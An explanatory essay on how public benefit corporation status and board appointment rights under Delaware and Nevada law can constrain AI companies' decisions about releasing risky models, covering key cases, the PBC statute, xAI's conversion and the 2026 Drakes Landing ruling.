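# Public Benefit Corporations and Constituency Directors as Safeguards for AI Safety

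## Whom directors must serve and who chooses them

A corporation acts through its board of directors, a small group that hires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. In an ordinary American company, the stockholders elect the board, which is legally expected to run the company for their financial benefit. Founders who want a company to serve another purpose as well have two main legal tools. They can organise it as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against stockholders' returns. They can also give a particular group, such as the employees or a trust, the right to choose directors, who are called constituency directors. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI systems, use forms of both.

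Suppose an AI company has finished training a model. Customers are waiting, and a rival will have something similar within months. The company's testers think the model could help people break into computer networks, though they cannot say how likely serious harm is. The board can release the model now, or hold it back for half a year and lose the revenue.

A board's decisions will depend partly on whose interests its directors must weigh and partly on who can appoint and remove them. Investors who dislike a delay can still remove directors who have a broad duty to the public. If the law tells directors to serve investors alone, investors can still sue them, even if safety-minded trustees appointed them.

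### What directors owe, and how courts check it

Most of the relevant law is Delaware's. A majority of Fortune 500 companies have incorporated there, according to Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a reference note for lawyers, and courts elsewhere widely follow Delaware's rulings on directors. The state's corporation statute gives the board control of the company's business. Stockholders have two basic rights, to elect directors and to sell their shares, but they do not manage the company. Even a majority holder cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. In 2015 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the trial court that hears most of these disputes, ruled that stockholders could not rewrite the by-laws to give themselves that power. They have to elect a different board and leave the decision to it.

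Voting power need not be proportional to equity, either. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Court of Chancery ruling on Meta, Facebook's parent company, Laster (2024) recorded that Mark Zuckerberg held only 13.6% of the equity but a majority of the votes, because his shares carried ten votes each.

Because directors control other people's capital, courts hold them to fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for those they serve, not for themselves or a third party. In an ordinary Delaware company, they serve the corporation and its stockholders. Laster grounds this in the nature of a share, which gives the company a stockholder's money with no date for repayment, and the directors' task is to make that money grow over the long run. Directors owe lenders, employees and customers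 what their contracts promise.

When directors breach their duties, they usually injure the company, but they also control its lawsuits, so the law lets a stockholder sue on its behalf in a derivative suit. Laster explains that this right belongs to whoever has the claim on what remains after the company pays its fixed debts. In his example, a company worth $100 owes $70, so the remaining $30 belongs to stockholders and they may sue. If its value falls to $60, it can't repay its creditors in full, so the claim on what remains is theirs and they may sue as well. They still sue over harm to the company, because even then directors owe no duties to the creditors themselves. People injured by an AI model may have other claims against the company that released it, but they cannot sue its directors for breach of fiduciary duty.

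Courts also distinguish what directors ought to do from the test judges apply afterwards, which is usually very forgiving. Under the business judgment rule, as Ross Aronstam & Moritz's *Delaware’s Business Judgment Rule* describes it, judges do not second-guess the merits of a decision if the directors were independent, had no personal interest in it, took due care, informed themselves and acted rationally. Courts apply stricter tests in two situations. When directors fight off a takeover or sell control, they must show that their conduct was reasonable, a test called enhanced scrutiny. When they stand on both sides of a deal, they must usually prove that it was entirely fair.

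### Where the duty to stockholders binds

All three tests came up in a dispute over a company with an openly non-financial purpose. The classified-advertising site craigslist was a for-profit Delaware corporation, but its majority stockholders, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, ran it largely as a community service. Nearly all listings were free, the site sold no advertising space, and it had a staff of about thirty-four. In 2004 eBay bought 28.4% of the company from a third stockholder, who had been pressing for more revenue. Three years later eBay launched a rival site in the United States, as its contract allowed. Newmark and Buckmaster responded in January 2008 with three measures, and eBay sued.

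Chandler (2010), in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, took the measures one at a time:

- **A staggered board.** Only one of the three seats would now come up for election each year. Chandler applied the business judgment rule and let this stand.
- **An offer of new shares.** Any holder who gave craigslist a right of first refusal over five shares would receive one new share. Newmark and Buckmaster accepted, eBay declined, and its stake fell to 24.9%. The two men were on both sides of this bargain, so Chandler reviewed it for entire fairness and cancelled it.
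- **A rights plan, or "poison pill".** If eBay or either of the two men bought even 0.01% more of the stock, or an outsider reached 15%, stockholders could buy new shares for a tiny fraction of a cent. Such plans deter buyers by threatening to dilute them. Chandler applied enhanced scrutiny and cancelled this too.

The two men defended the plan as protection for the site's culture, arguing that after they died, eBay might buy shares from their heirs and turn a public service into a source of revenue. Chandler replied that concern for anyone other than stockholders "must lead at some point to value for stockholders". *The eBay Decision* (2010), a summary by the law firm Skadden, highlights the ruling's most quoted sentence: directors may not use such a plan to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization".

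That sentence applies more narrowly than its fame suggests. eBay challenged three measures. It did not ask the court to make craigslist charge for listings, and Chandler did not order craigslist to do so. Craigslist had passed up revenue for years, but its purpose became a legal problem when its directors cited that purpose to justify restricting another stockholder.

The case also shows how easily a group can lose a seat on a board. Craigslist used cumulative voting, under which a stockholder may put all of its votes on one candidate. With three seats open, a holder with a fraction *s* of the shares can give one candidate 3*s* votes per share outstanding. The other holders have 3(1 − *s*) votes, which they must split among three candidates to win every seat, giving each 1 − *s*. The minority is therefore sure of a seat when 3*s* exceeds 1 − *s*, or when *s* exceeds one quarter. The dilution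 cut eBay's stake from 28.4%, which was above this threshold, to 24.9%, which was just below it. Evidence at trial suggested that Newmark and Buckmaster had picked the five-to-one ratio for this reason. Chandler reversed the dilution but upheld the staggered board under the most lenient of the three tests. The staggered board alone was enough to end eBay's assured seat, because a holder needs more than half the votes to be sure of winning when only one seat is open.

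Discretion narrows much further when a board sells the company. The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings*. Pantry Pride had made a hostile bid for the cosmetics company Revlon. Revlon's board first bought back 10 million shares in exchange for notes, a form of debt. It then sought a friendlier buyer and chose Forstmann Little, a private equity firm, at $57.25 a share. Pantry Pride had offered $56.25 and announced that it would top any Forstmann offer. The board nevertheless gave Forstmann contractual protections that ended the auction, and in return Forstmann promised to support the notes' market price, which had dropped.

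The court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. While Revlon was to remain independent, they could look after lenders if stockholders gained something from it, such as easier credit in future. Once the directors had decided to sell, stockholders could no longer benefit in that way, and the directors had to get them the best price, which is known as the Revlon duty. Terrell (2024), in *Revlon in Review*, writes that this duty begins when the company is for sale or its break-up has become inevitable.

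If two buyers bid cash for an AI company, an ordinary Delaware board cannot accept the lower bid on the grounds that the bidder would handle the company's models more carefully. The board can refuse to sell at all. Laster cites the Airgas case, in which directors kept a poison pill in place against an offer above the market price because they believed in good faith that the company was worth more over the long term. But once a board has decided to sell, it has very little freedom to choose who gets the models on any basis other than price.

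*McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* tested whether directors' duties to stockholders could require them to consider harm to the public. James McRitchie, who sued Meta's directors, pointed out that most investors own shares across the whole market. If Meta raises its profits by harming the wider economy, these investors lose on their other shares what they gain on Meta. He argued that directors should therefore treat harm to the economy as harm to their stockholders. In his complaint, he contrasted the $5 billion Meta said it had spent on safety with the $44 billion it spent buying back its own stock in 2021. His argument would have been valuable for AI safety, since an accident large enough to damage the whole economy would hurt nearly every investor's portfolio.

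Laster dismissed the case in April 2024 without a trial. He held that directors serve stockholders only as investors in that one company. No earlier Delaware decision had been explicit about this, but he found it implicit in many of them. For example, the Supreme Court had told Revlon's directors to disregard noteholders' interests, even though current stockholders probably held much of the company's new debt. In merger cases, judges do not ask whether the seller's stockholders also own shares in the buyer. They also treat a director's large stake in the company as a reason to trust the director, whereas under McRitchie's theory it would be a conflict of interest.

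He also objected on policy grounds. Drawing on the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, he noted that what is good for a portfolio can be bad for the public. For example, an investor who owns every firm in an industry gains if they all cut output and raise prices. He doubted that one small state could police the harms that companies do to outsiders, since any company that disliked the result could incorporate elsewhere, and he thought regulation was the better tool. This is a trial court's ruling, but it rests on Supreme Court decisions that the trial court had no power to change.

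### How much room is left for safety

An ordinary company can still spend heavily on safety. Chandler himself wrote that under the business judgment rule the court will not question rational judgments about how charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular corporate culture eventually benefit stockholders. Laster went further, saying that directors can and should consider a company's effects on society when these influence its long-term value, because a company that makes itself a pariah will not stay valuable.

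The board with the unreleased model can therefore hold it back with little legal risk, provided it gives a business reason. It can record that a serious incident would bring lawsuits, drive away business customers and invite harsh regulation, and that avoiding these is worth six months of lost sales. A court would be very unlikely to question that reasoning. Open Casebook's *Other Stakeholders*, a chapter from an online law textbook, calls the debate over whom directors serve almost irrelevant in normal times, from a purely legal point of view. According to the chapter, lawyers for a very long time had only one reported case to cite, *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), in which Henry Ford testified that he was withholding dividends to benefit workers and customers. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled against him. On the chapter's reading, he would almost certainly have won if he had said that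 the company needed the cash for future investment.

The content of the directors' duty matters when an accident could do more damage than the company is worth. In an invented example, a company is worth $100 billion, and releasing its model carries a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. Delay would remove that risk but cost the company $3 billion. The expected damage to society is $10 billion, so society is better off with the delay. Stockholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss from the accident is at most $1 billion, and they do better if the company releases. The worse the possible accident, the larger the share of the damage that stockholders do not bear. Directors could probably still delay without being held liable, since no judge would redo the calculation. But they would have to justify the delay by claiming a benefit to stockholders that they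 did not believe in.

Honest directors may refuse to do that. The Open Casebook chapter makes the same point about boards in general, that a conscientious director may vote differently depending on what the company's lawyers say her duty is, whether or not anyone could enforce it. The business judgment rule allows directors to put safety first but doesn't require it. Directors who study the testers' report and release the model anyway, in the rational belief that this serves stockholders, have the same protection as directors who wait. But Delaware directors may not knowingly have the company break the law for profit, even where the fine would cost less than obeying. If a statute required the company to finish certain tests before release, an ordinary board would have to finish them.

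Scholars still argue over how settled the Delaware rule is. Miller (2023) finds it shocking that eminent professors call the question open, since the state's Supreme Court answered it in the 1980s. Boatright (2017), in *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark*, concludes that even a legal requirement to maximise stockholder value may leave room for a company to pursue a social benefit. In practice the two positions are closer than they sound, because Miller's rule still lets directors help others when doing so is rationally related to a benefit for stockholders, and most safety spending at an AI company would pass that test. They disagree about a board that openly says it is giving up stockholders' money for the public's sake, and on that question the rulings favour Miller.

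### Changing the duty or changing who appoints

Many American states have loosened the duty through constituency statutes, which typically allow directors of an ordinary company to consider how their decisions affect employees, customers, suppliers and local communities as well as stockholders. Most of these laws do not require a board to protect the non-stockholder groups, and they give those groups no vote and no board seat. Delaware has no constituency statute, so a company incorporated there cannot rely on one.

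A constituency director is one chosen by a particular group, and the term is unrelated to constituency statutes. A charter, the founding document that a company files with the state, can let preferred stockholders, employees or a trust choose directors. The Open Casebook chapter mentions a Delaware company, Trados, whose preferred stockholders nominated most of its board. An AI company could have a full board of constituency directors in Delaware, which has no constituency statute, or none in a state that has one. Being chosen by one group does not by itself entitle a director to serve that group first, an issue that came before the Delaware courts in *Guilbeau v. Footprint*.

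It is less clear whether an ordinary Delaware company can rewrite the duty in its own charter. According to Practical Law's note, a charter provision altering directors' fiduciary duties has no effect unless a statute authorises it, and that authority is limited. Laster reads the statute more generously, suggesting that a charter could confine the company to businesses that do not profit at the expense of the wider economy, or could state that directors owe their duties to someone other than the usual stockholder. Meta's charter had no such clause, so he did not have to decide whether one would be valid, and founders who relied on one would be taking a risk.

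The PBC is the safer route because the legislature has already approved it. The company's charter names a public benefit, and section 365 of the corporation statute requires directors to balance that benefit against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, had long argued that reformers should stop pretending that directors were already free to put other groups first, and should seek laws giving those groups enforceable rights. Laster notes that Strine called for much wider use of PBCs after leaving the bench.

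PBC status does not change who elects the board. If the company with the unreleased model were a PBC with ordinary stockholders, its directors could record the danger to outsiders as a reason in its own right for delaying release, but the investors could vote them out for it at the next election. If it were an ordinary company whose directors answered to a trust, investors could not vote them out, but the directors would still need to explain how the delay made the investors better off.

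## Delaware's public benefit corporation statute

The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 47*, which took effect on 1 August 2013, created the state's public benefit corporation (PBC) by adding eight short sections, 361 to 368, to its corporation law. Legislators have amended them since, most heavily in 2020, and the current text is in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*.

A PBC is in most respects a normal company, because section 361 applies the general corporation law to it except where one of the eight sections sets a different rule. Section 368 limits those different rules to PBCs, so directors of an ordinary corporation cannot use them as a defence.

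### A named benefit and a three-way balance

A PBC's charter must identify at least one specific public benefit. Section 362 defines this as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. Scientific, educational, medical and technological effects qualify, and the list is open-ended. An AI company could name the prevention of serious accidents. It could instead name the spread of useful AI, and its directors could then cite that benefit as a reason to release a model early.

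Section 365(a) requires directors to balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and the named benefit, but it sets no weights for them. In the earlier hypothetical, the board of a company worth $100 billion can spend $3 billion on a delay that spares society $10 billion of expected damage. If the company is a PBC, its directors can record the true figures and still choose to delay. They can also release the model on the same figures if they decide that the lost revenue and customers' need for the product weigh more.

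A court would probably uphold either decision under section 365(b), which provides that directors meet their fiduciary duties if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This is close to a statutory version of the business judgment rule. The board with the unreleased model would satisfy it by studying the testers' report, excluding any director with a personal stake in the outcome, and reaching a decision that some sensible person could approve.

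Under Section 365(c), a director's stock in the company creates a conflict of interest only where it would in an ordinary company. According to Freedom Bunker's blog post *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), each of Anthropic's seven co-founders was selling about $280 million of shares in the offering. A director with a holding that size can still count as disinterested when she weighs the share price against the risk to the public.

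Under Section 365(b), directors also owe no duty to a person merely because the charter names that person's interests or the company's conduct affects them, so the intended beneficiaries have no claim of their own. If criminals used the released model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could not sue the directors for balancing interests badly, even if the charter named the safety of computer networks as the company's purpose.

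The balancing duty gives directors more room in a sale than the Revlon duty gives an ordinary board. Section 365(a) makes no exception for a sale, so on its wording a PBC board could prefer a lower bid from a buyer who would handle the models more carefully. If the deal were a merger, the stockholders would still have to approve it.

### What the company must report

A PBC must identify itself as one in the heading of its charter, on its stock certificates and in every notice of a stockholders' meeting, so that investors know what they are buying. The 2013 act also required the company's name to include "public benefit corporation" or its abbreviation. That is now optional, but a company that leaves both out must generally tell people that it is a PBC before issuing shares to them. Public offerings registered under federal securities law are exempt from this notice requirement.

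Section 366 requires the company to give stockholders a statement at least once every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did.

The board chooses the objectives and the measures it uses to report on them. An AI company's board could adopt the objective that outside specialists examine every major model before release, then report how many models they examined and how long they had. It could instead aim to publish safety research and report success based on the number of papers. Both statements could comply with section 366, but only the first would help an investor judge how the company handles a dangerous release. An AI company may also release several models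 between reports.

Many other states require more than Delaware does. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020), a law firm's note, contrasts Delaware with states that require public annual reports, third-party evaluations, or a director or officer with special responsibility for the public benefit. Delaware leaves such additions to the company. Under section 366(c), the charter or by-laws may require more frequent statements, publication of those statements, or the use of a third party's standard or certification.

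### Who can sue, and how much stock they need

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and section 367 requires them to hold a minimum stake on the day they file. The minimum is 2% of the outstanding shares or, for a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Practical Law's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (2020) notes that several holders can combine their shares to reach the minimum.

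The two tests are equal when 2% of a company is worth exactly $2 million, which happens at a market value of $100 million. Above that, the dollar amount is the easier test. Anthropic, a Delaware PBC, shows how far apart they can be. It priced its shares at $83 in November 2026 for a listing on Nasdaq:

- **The dollar test.** $2,000,000 ÷ $83 = 24,096.4, so plaintiffs would need 24,097 shares.
- **The percentage test.** Freedom Bunker puts the number of shares outstanding after the offering at about 13.20 billion. Two percent of that is 264 million shares, worth about $21.9 billion.

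The percentage test therefore requires almost 11,000 times as much stock. At the offer price, 241 people with 100 shares each could together meet the dollar test, as could one wealthy individual or a small pension fund. If the stock fell to $40, plaintiffs would need 50,000 shares to reach $2 million.

Before Anthropic's listing, almost no one could sue, because plaintiffs needed the full 2% of shares. That would have cost more than $10 billion at the $58.90 a share that Freedom Bunker reports investors paid in May. A challenge to the balancing decisions of OpenAI's PBC still requires 2% of the shares. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that OpenAI does not plan to go public before 2027.

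The $2 million threshold for listed companies helps potential plaintiffs less than it might appear to, because section 367 leaves the usual conditions for derivative suits in place. Under one of these, section 327, a plaintiff must generally have owned stock at the time of the disputed conduct, so a safety group could not wait for a reckless release and then buy $2 million of shares to sue over it.

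Plaintiffs would also need an unusual motive, because a stockholder who forces the company to delay a profitable model loses money along with the other stockholders. The statute relies on stockholders to enforce the public's interests even when doing so hurts them financially. An investor who thinks the directors gave too much weight to safety can also use section 367 to sue them for neglecting stockholders.

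The 2013 version of the statute applied the threshold only to derivative suits, so stockholders could avoid it by bringing another kind of action. The 2020 amendments extended it to individual suits and every other kind of action to enforce the balance.

### Why directors rarely face damages

Directors who lose such a suit will usually pay no damages. Section 102(b)(7) of the general corporation law allows a charter to waive directors' personal liability for damages when they breach the duty of care. Large companies routinely include this waiver, known as exculpation. It cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law or improper personal gain. Whether directors can face damages for a failure to balance therefore depends on the kind of breach.

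The 2013 statute let a charter provide that a failure to balance by directors without a conflict of interest was neither bad faith nor disloyalty. Without that provision, directors ran some risk of liability. The 2020 amendments reversed the default. Under the current section 365(c), such a failure is not bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of section 102(b)(7) unless the charter makes it so. The same rule applies to section 145, which governs when a company may cover its directors' legal costs and liabilities.

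If the board with the unreleased model approves its release without opening the testers' report, the decision is uninformed and section 365(b) does not protect it. Stockholders with enough shares might then prove a breach. But the directors had no conflict of interest, so if the charter contains the usual waiver, they owe no damages, however much harm the model does.

A court could still order the company to act or to stop, but this remedy is weak for a model release. Stockholders would have to learn about the testers' findings and get to court before the release, and section 366 requires the company to send them a statement only every two years. If the company has already published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), no order can retrieve the copies.

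Founders who want to expose directors to more personal liability can use the exception in section 365(c). Their charter can provide that a failure to balance may count as bad faith or disloyalty even without a conflict of interest, so that the waiver doesn't cover it. They might then struggle to recruit directors, since few people would risk heavy personal liability over a contested judgment about AI risk. The added liability could also make directors more careful about stockholders' returns, because section 365(a) protects those too.

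### Joining and leaving the form

The original act made it hard for an existing company to become a PBC. Holders of 90% of each class of stock had to agree, including classes that normally had no vote, and a stockholder who had not agreed could have the Court of Chancery appraise their shares at fair value. A PBC needed the approval of two-thirds of each class to give up that status, or to enter a merger that would swap its stock for shares in a company without the same public benefit.

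By 2020, the shareholder vote required to become a public benefit corporation had fallen to two-thirds. That year's amendments lowered the vote for becoming or ceasing to be one to a majority of the outstanding shares, according to Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). CSC (2020), a corporate filings firm, adds that the amendments abolished the special appraisal right for shareholders of companies becoming public benefit corporations. The amendments took effect on 16 July 2020.

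The legislature did this mainly by deleting the special voting rules from Section 363, which now contains only a ban on mergers between PBCs and certain nonprofits. Charter amendments follow the general corporation law, under which the board first approves the change and then holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote must approve it.

A hypothetical company shows how this affected minority holders. It has 80 million voting shares and 20 million non-voting shares, and a safety foundation owns 7 million of the non-voting shares. Under the 2013 rule, the company could stop being a public benefit corporation only with approval from two-thirds of each class, including about 13.3 million non-voting shares. The other non-voting holders had only 13 million, so the foundation could block the change alone. Under the current rule, approval from just over 40 million voting shares is enough,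 and the foundation has no vote unless the charter gives it one.

A charter can restore much of this protection. The general corporation law allows a charter to require a larger vote than the statutory minimum, and stockholders cannot remove that requirement by a smaller vote. The charter can also give one class of shares a veto. How hard it is for a PBC to abandon its purpose therefore depends largely on the terms of its charter and on who controls the votes. At an AI company, the founders and early investors write those terms, often years before anyone knows what the company's models will be able to do.

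### How xAI dropped its benefit status

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, gave up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation. This form is Nevada's counterpart to the PBC, and its rules are stricter than Delaware's. Musk started the company in this form in 2023. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that its purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Those words follow the definition of the general public benefit that Nevada requires every benefit corporation to pursue, in the *Benefit Corporations* chapter of the Nevada Revised Statutes.

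| | Delaware, 2013 | Delaware, current | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote to leave | Two-thirds of each class | Majority of voting shares | Two-thirds of each class |
| Report | Every two years, to stockholders | Same | Every year, to shareholders and on the company's website |
| Measure of success | Chosen by the board | Same | A third party's standard |
| Who can enforce | Holders of 2%, or of $2 million in a listed company | Same, for every kind of suit | The company, any director, holders of 2% of a class, holders of 5% of a parent company, or anyone the articles name |

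Nevada law requires a benefit corporation to measure itself against a standard written by an independent body, but nobody has to audit or certify the result. The Decoder overstated this requirement when it wrote that an outsider had to assess xAI every year. The board must also tell shareholders whether, in its own opinion, the company materially failed to pursue its purpose. Nevada's law shares some of Delaware's gaps. Directors owe the beneficiaries no duty, and the company pays no damages for failing to create a public benefit.

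In May 2024 xAI gave up its public benefit corporation status without a public announcement. A May 2025 article on OpenAI still listed xAI among AI companies with that status (Fortune, 2025). CNBC later reported the change, based on records filed with Nevada's secretary of state. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, an account of CNBC's report, notes that xAI dropped the status while Musk was in a lawsuit with OpenAI, a company he had helped run.

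xAI's shareholders were the people best placed to object. Nevada required the approval of two-thirds of every class, including classes that otherwise had no vote, so holders of just over a third of any class could have blocked the change. Those who lost the vote had little recourse. The benefit chapter entitles shareholders who oppose a company's entry into the form to sell it their shares at market value, but gives no matching right when a company leaves. A director or a holder of 2% of a class could have argued in court that the board had failed to consider the effects on society, as the law required. But the directors did not have to give society priority, and a judge would have presumed that they had acted properly. Grok's users and the wider public had no vote and could not sue.

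xAI has since become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which raised about $75 billion in its own stock market listing in June 2026, according to WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*. Had xAI kept its benefit status, a merger that ended it would have required two-thirds of every class again. The episode says little about whether the status had ever affected the company's decisions, but it does show that a demanding vote gives little protection when the shareholders themselves are willing to drop the purpose.

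### Whether directors use their freedom to help others

After xAI gave up its benefit corporation status, its directors could still consider the public and other groups, because Nevada's constituency statute permits this at ordinary companies. They were no longer required to, so the practical effect of the change depends on how they use that permission.

The most direct evidence comes from company sales. More than thirty states passed constituency statutes, many during the wave of hostile takeovers in the 1980s, partly to let boards protect workers and towns. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examined what boards obtained when they sold to private equity firms, which buy companies to raise their financial returns and often cut jobs. The sample had 110 sales of public companies between 2000 and 2019, each worth at least $50 million, in 17 states with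 such statutes. The study used the merger agreements and the documents sent to stockholders to record what each group received.

The boards did bargain. The median sale took about 172 days from first contact with the buyer to a signed agreement, and the price rose during that time in 78% of cases. Stockholders received an average premium of 30% over the earlier share price. Executives gained an average of $60.6 million on their own shares and $24.5 million in pay connected with the deal. A few huge deals raised those averages, and the medians were $13.1 million and $8.1 million.

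Other groups got very little:

- **Employees.** About 3% of the agreements limited the buyer's freedom to fire people. In 68%, the buyer promised to maintain the pay of workers it chose to keep, typically for a year.
- **Customers, suppliers and lenders.** One buyer promised to respect the company's existing privacy policy. Suppliers and lenders received nothing in any deal.
- **Communities and the environment.** In 8% of the deals the buyer pledged to keep the headquarters where it was, and in 4% to continue local investment or charity. No agreement protected the environment.

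Most of these promises were also hard to enforce. In 94% of the deals, the agreement expressly denied employees and other outsiders the right to enforce provisions that benefited them. The buyers of the food company Heinz pledged to keep its headquarters in Pittsburgh and continue its local giving. Two months after the sale closed, the company announced 600 job cuts, 350 of them in Pittsburgh.

Bebchuk and colleagues tested several possible explanations for the directors' conduct. One was that the statutes left unclear whether boards could favour other groups at stockholders' expense, but the results were much the same in about three dozen deals under statutes that explicitly refuse to put stockholders first. Another was that directors feared stockholders would vote down a deal with a lower price. To test this, the researchers looked at 30 deals with a premium above 25% and the support of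 more than 70% of the outstanding shares, where the board had room to trade some of the price for protections. Only two contained any: a one-year promise to keep a headquarters where commercially reasonable, and a promise to retain 25 named employees. The researchers attribute the lack of protections to incentives, because directors and executives own stock, often receive payments from the sale, and gain nothing from protecting workers after it.

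The study has no comparison group of sales in states without constituency statutes. The researchers argue that they did not need one, because a law cannot have produced protections that hardly exist. That argument holds for the terms of completed sales, but the study does not include sales that boards refused out of concern for workers. The researchers think such refusals were rare, since a board with that concern could have negotiated protections as part of a sale, and almost no boards did. This inference is reasonable, but it does not apply to a board that distrusted any promise a buyer made.

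The results apply only partly to AI safety. A sale is an unusually bad time to test directors' concern for others, because many of them leave afterwards and will not face the consequences. The board of an AI company that releases a dangerous model will still be there to deal with the lawsuits and regulators. PBC directors also have a duty to balance stockholders' interests with those of others, whereas a constituency statute only permits directors to consider other interests. But so few people can enforce that duty, and the penalties are so light, that in practice it may work much like permission. PBC directors usually own stock as well, and stockholders usually elect them, so the incentives that Bebchuk and colleagues blame are present in both kinds of company.

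Research on PBCs themselves has focused more on which companies adopt the form, how they raise money and whether they publish their reports than on whether their directors decide differently. The form's effect on directors' decisions is hard to isolate because founders who choose it tend to care about a social purpose already, so a PBC that behaves better than its rivals might have done so as an ordinary company. A convincing study would need companies that changed status for reasons unrelated to their purpose. It would also need records of decisions in which profit and the public benefit conflicted, but boards rarely publish such records.

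### What defenders say the form achieves

Defenders of the PBC can accept most of this and reply that the form was designed to protect directors who already want to act on a purpose, not to persuade those who don't. If craigslist had been a PBC, its directors could have cited a lawful purpose for their rights plan, although a court would still have asked whether they were using it to entrench themselves. In the more common case, where investors sue over a costly delay, section 365(b) protects directors who say openly that they put the public first. The company's records can then show what they believed about the risk.

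This protection matters most when a board is divided or under pressure. If a director wants to hold a model back, the company's lawyers can no longer tell her that the law requires her to put returns first. She may still lose the argument, since colleagues who want to release the model have the same protection.

The defenders also claim that the form gives investors advance notice that returns may suffer. People who buy stock in a PBC have less ground for complaint when its board spends money on safety, and those who dislike the terms can invest elsewhere. There is some sign that investors take notice. Fortune reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a fully normal company. Anthropic nevertheless raised $107.3 billion in its offering and a linked private sale of shares, and Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report that demand for the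 offering neared seven times the number of shares available. Some of those buyers may have accepted that the company would give up profits for safety, while others may have concluded that it seldom would, and the level of demand doesn't show how many held each view.

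## The first ruling on public benefit directors' duties: Drakes Landing

On 29 July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026) that the Revlon duty to seek the best price does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC). According to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, this was the first Delaware ruling directly on PBC directors' duties, and the state's PBC statute was by then nearly thirteen years old. The law firm Weil reports that nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs had already listed their shares or were planning to.

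### A rescue loan that transferred control

MPower Financing, PBC lends money to international students to attend college in the United States. It borrows that money from banks and other lenders, and by 2025 it had made more than $600 million of loans. The terms of its borrowing required it to have at least $17 million in cash on 31 January 2025. In October 2024, MPower had hired an investment bank to sell up to $100 million of new shares at more than $20 each, but the effort failed.

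On 30 January, a day before the deadline, two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, offered to fill the gap with a $20 million loan. MPower already owed them nearly $109 million, and together they owned about a quarter of its common stock. Tilden Park had also chosen two of its directors. In return for the loan, the funds wanted the option to convert their existing debt into MPower shares at $2.04 each, a price they later raised to $2.25. MPower's last financing round, in 2021, had valued the shares at $15.50. Full conversion would have given the funds nearly 85% of the company.

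The board approved the outline terms the next day but kept the right to look for other offers. Tilden Park's two directors did not vote. The board then appointed a special committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, whom it told to look for a loan of the same size with less dilution. Rival lenders had nine days in March to study MPower's records and make offers. A group of existing stockholders offered to raise $20 million, and the adviser turned them away.

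MPower's lawyer and chief executive recommended a stockholder vote, and holders of more than half the stock wrote to object to the deal and ask for a vote. The committee approved the deal on 28 March without one. The funds lent $28.1 million and gained the right to appoint a majority of the board (seven directors) and to veto share issues, mergers and changes of management.

Holders of nearly 30% of the stock sued that August. They accused the committee members of breaching their fiduciary duties by not searching hard enough for a better deal, and accused the funds of aiding and abetting the breach. They also asked for an injunction but dropped that request at a hearing in April 2026. Nobody alleged that the deal was bad for students, and Cook did not quote the public benefit in MPower's charter in his decision.

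### Why the Revlon duty does not apply

Cook distinguished what directors must do from the test a judge later applies to their conduct. Earlier rulings were unclear about which of the two *Revlon* had set. The Delaware Supreme Court had written that *Revlon* created no new duty, but also that it imposed exactly one duty, to get stockholders the best price.

He reasoned that *Revlon* contradicts section 365(a) if it is a rule about what directors must do. A director cannot make price the primary objective of a sale and also balance price against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Even the plaintiff stockholders accepted that a court would have to modify *Revlon* for a PBC.

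If *Revlon* is a test for judges, part of it may still apply to PBCs. Courts examine sales of control more closely because greed and other motives can sway directors and their advisers, and PBC directors face the same temptations. Cook suggested that a judge might therefore ask whether a PBC board's balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness, a test he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny. He did not decide whether that test applies, because he could dismiss the case under section 365(b).

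### How section 365(b) ended the case

Section 365(b) is a safe harbour, a rule that protects directors who meet its conditions. Cook put the burden on the stockholders, who had to allege facts suggesting that the committee had missed at least one condition:

- **Disinterested.** The stockholders conceded that the committee members were disinterested and independent.
- **Informed.** Under the business judgment rule, they would have had to show gross negligence, which they admitted they could not do. Under enhanced scrutiny, they would have had to show that the committee's efforts to inform itself were unreasonable. Cook held that, because PBC directors must weigh three interests, such a claim has to address all three. The stockholders had attacked only the search for a better price.
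- **A decision that some person of sound judgment would approve.** Cook equated this condition with the law on corporate waste, under which a company must "literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave". MPower got cash that it urgently needed.

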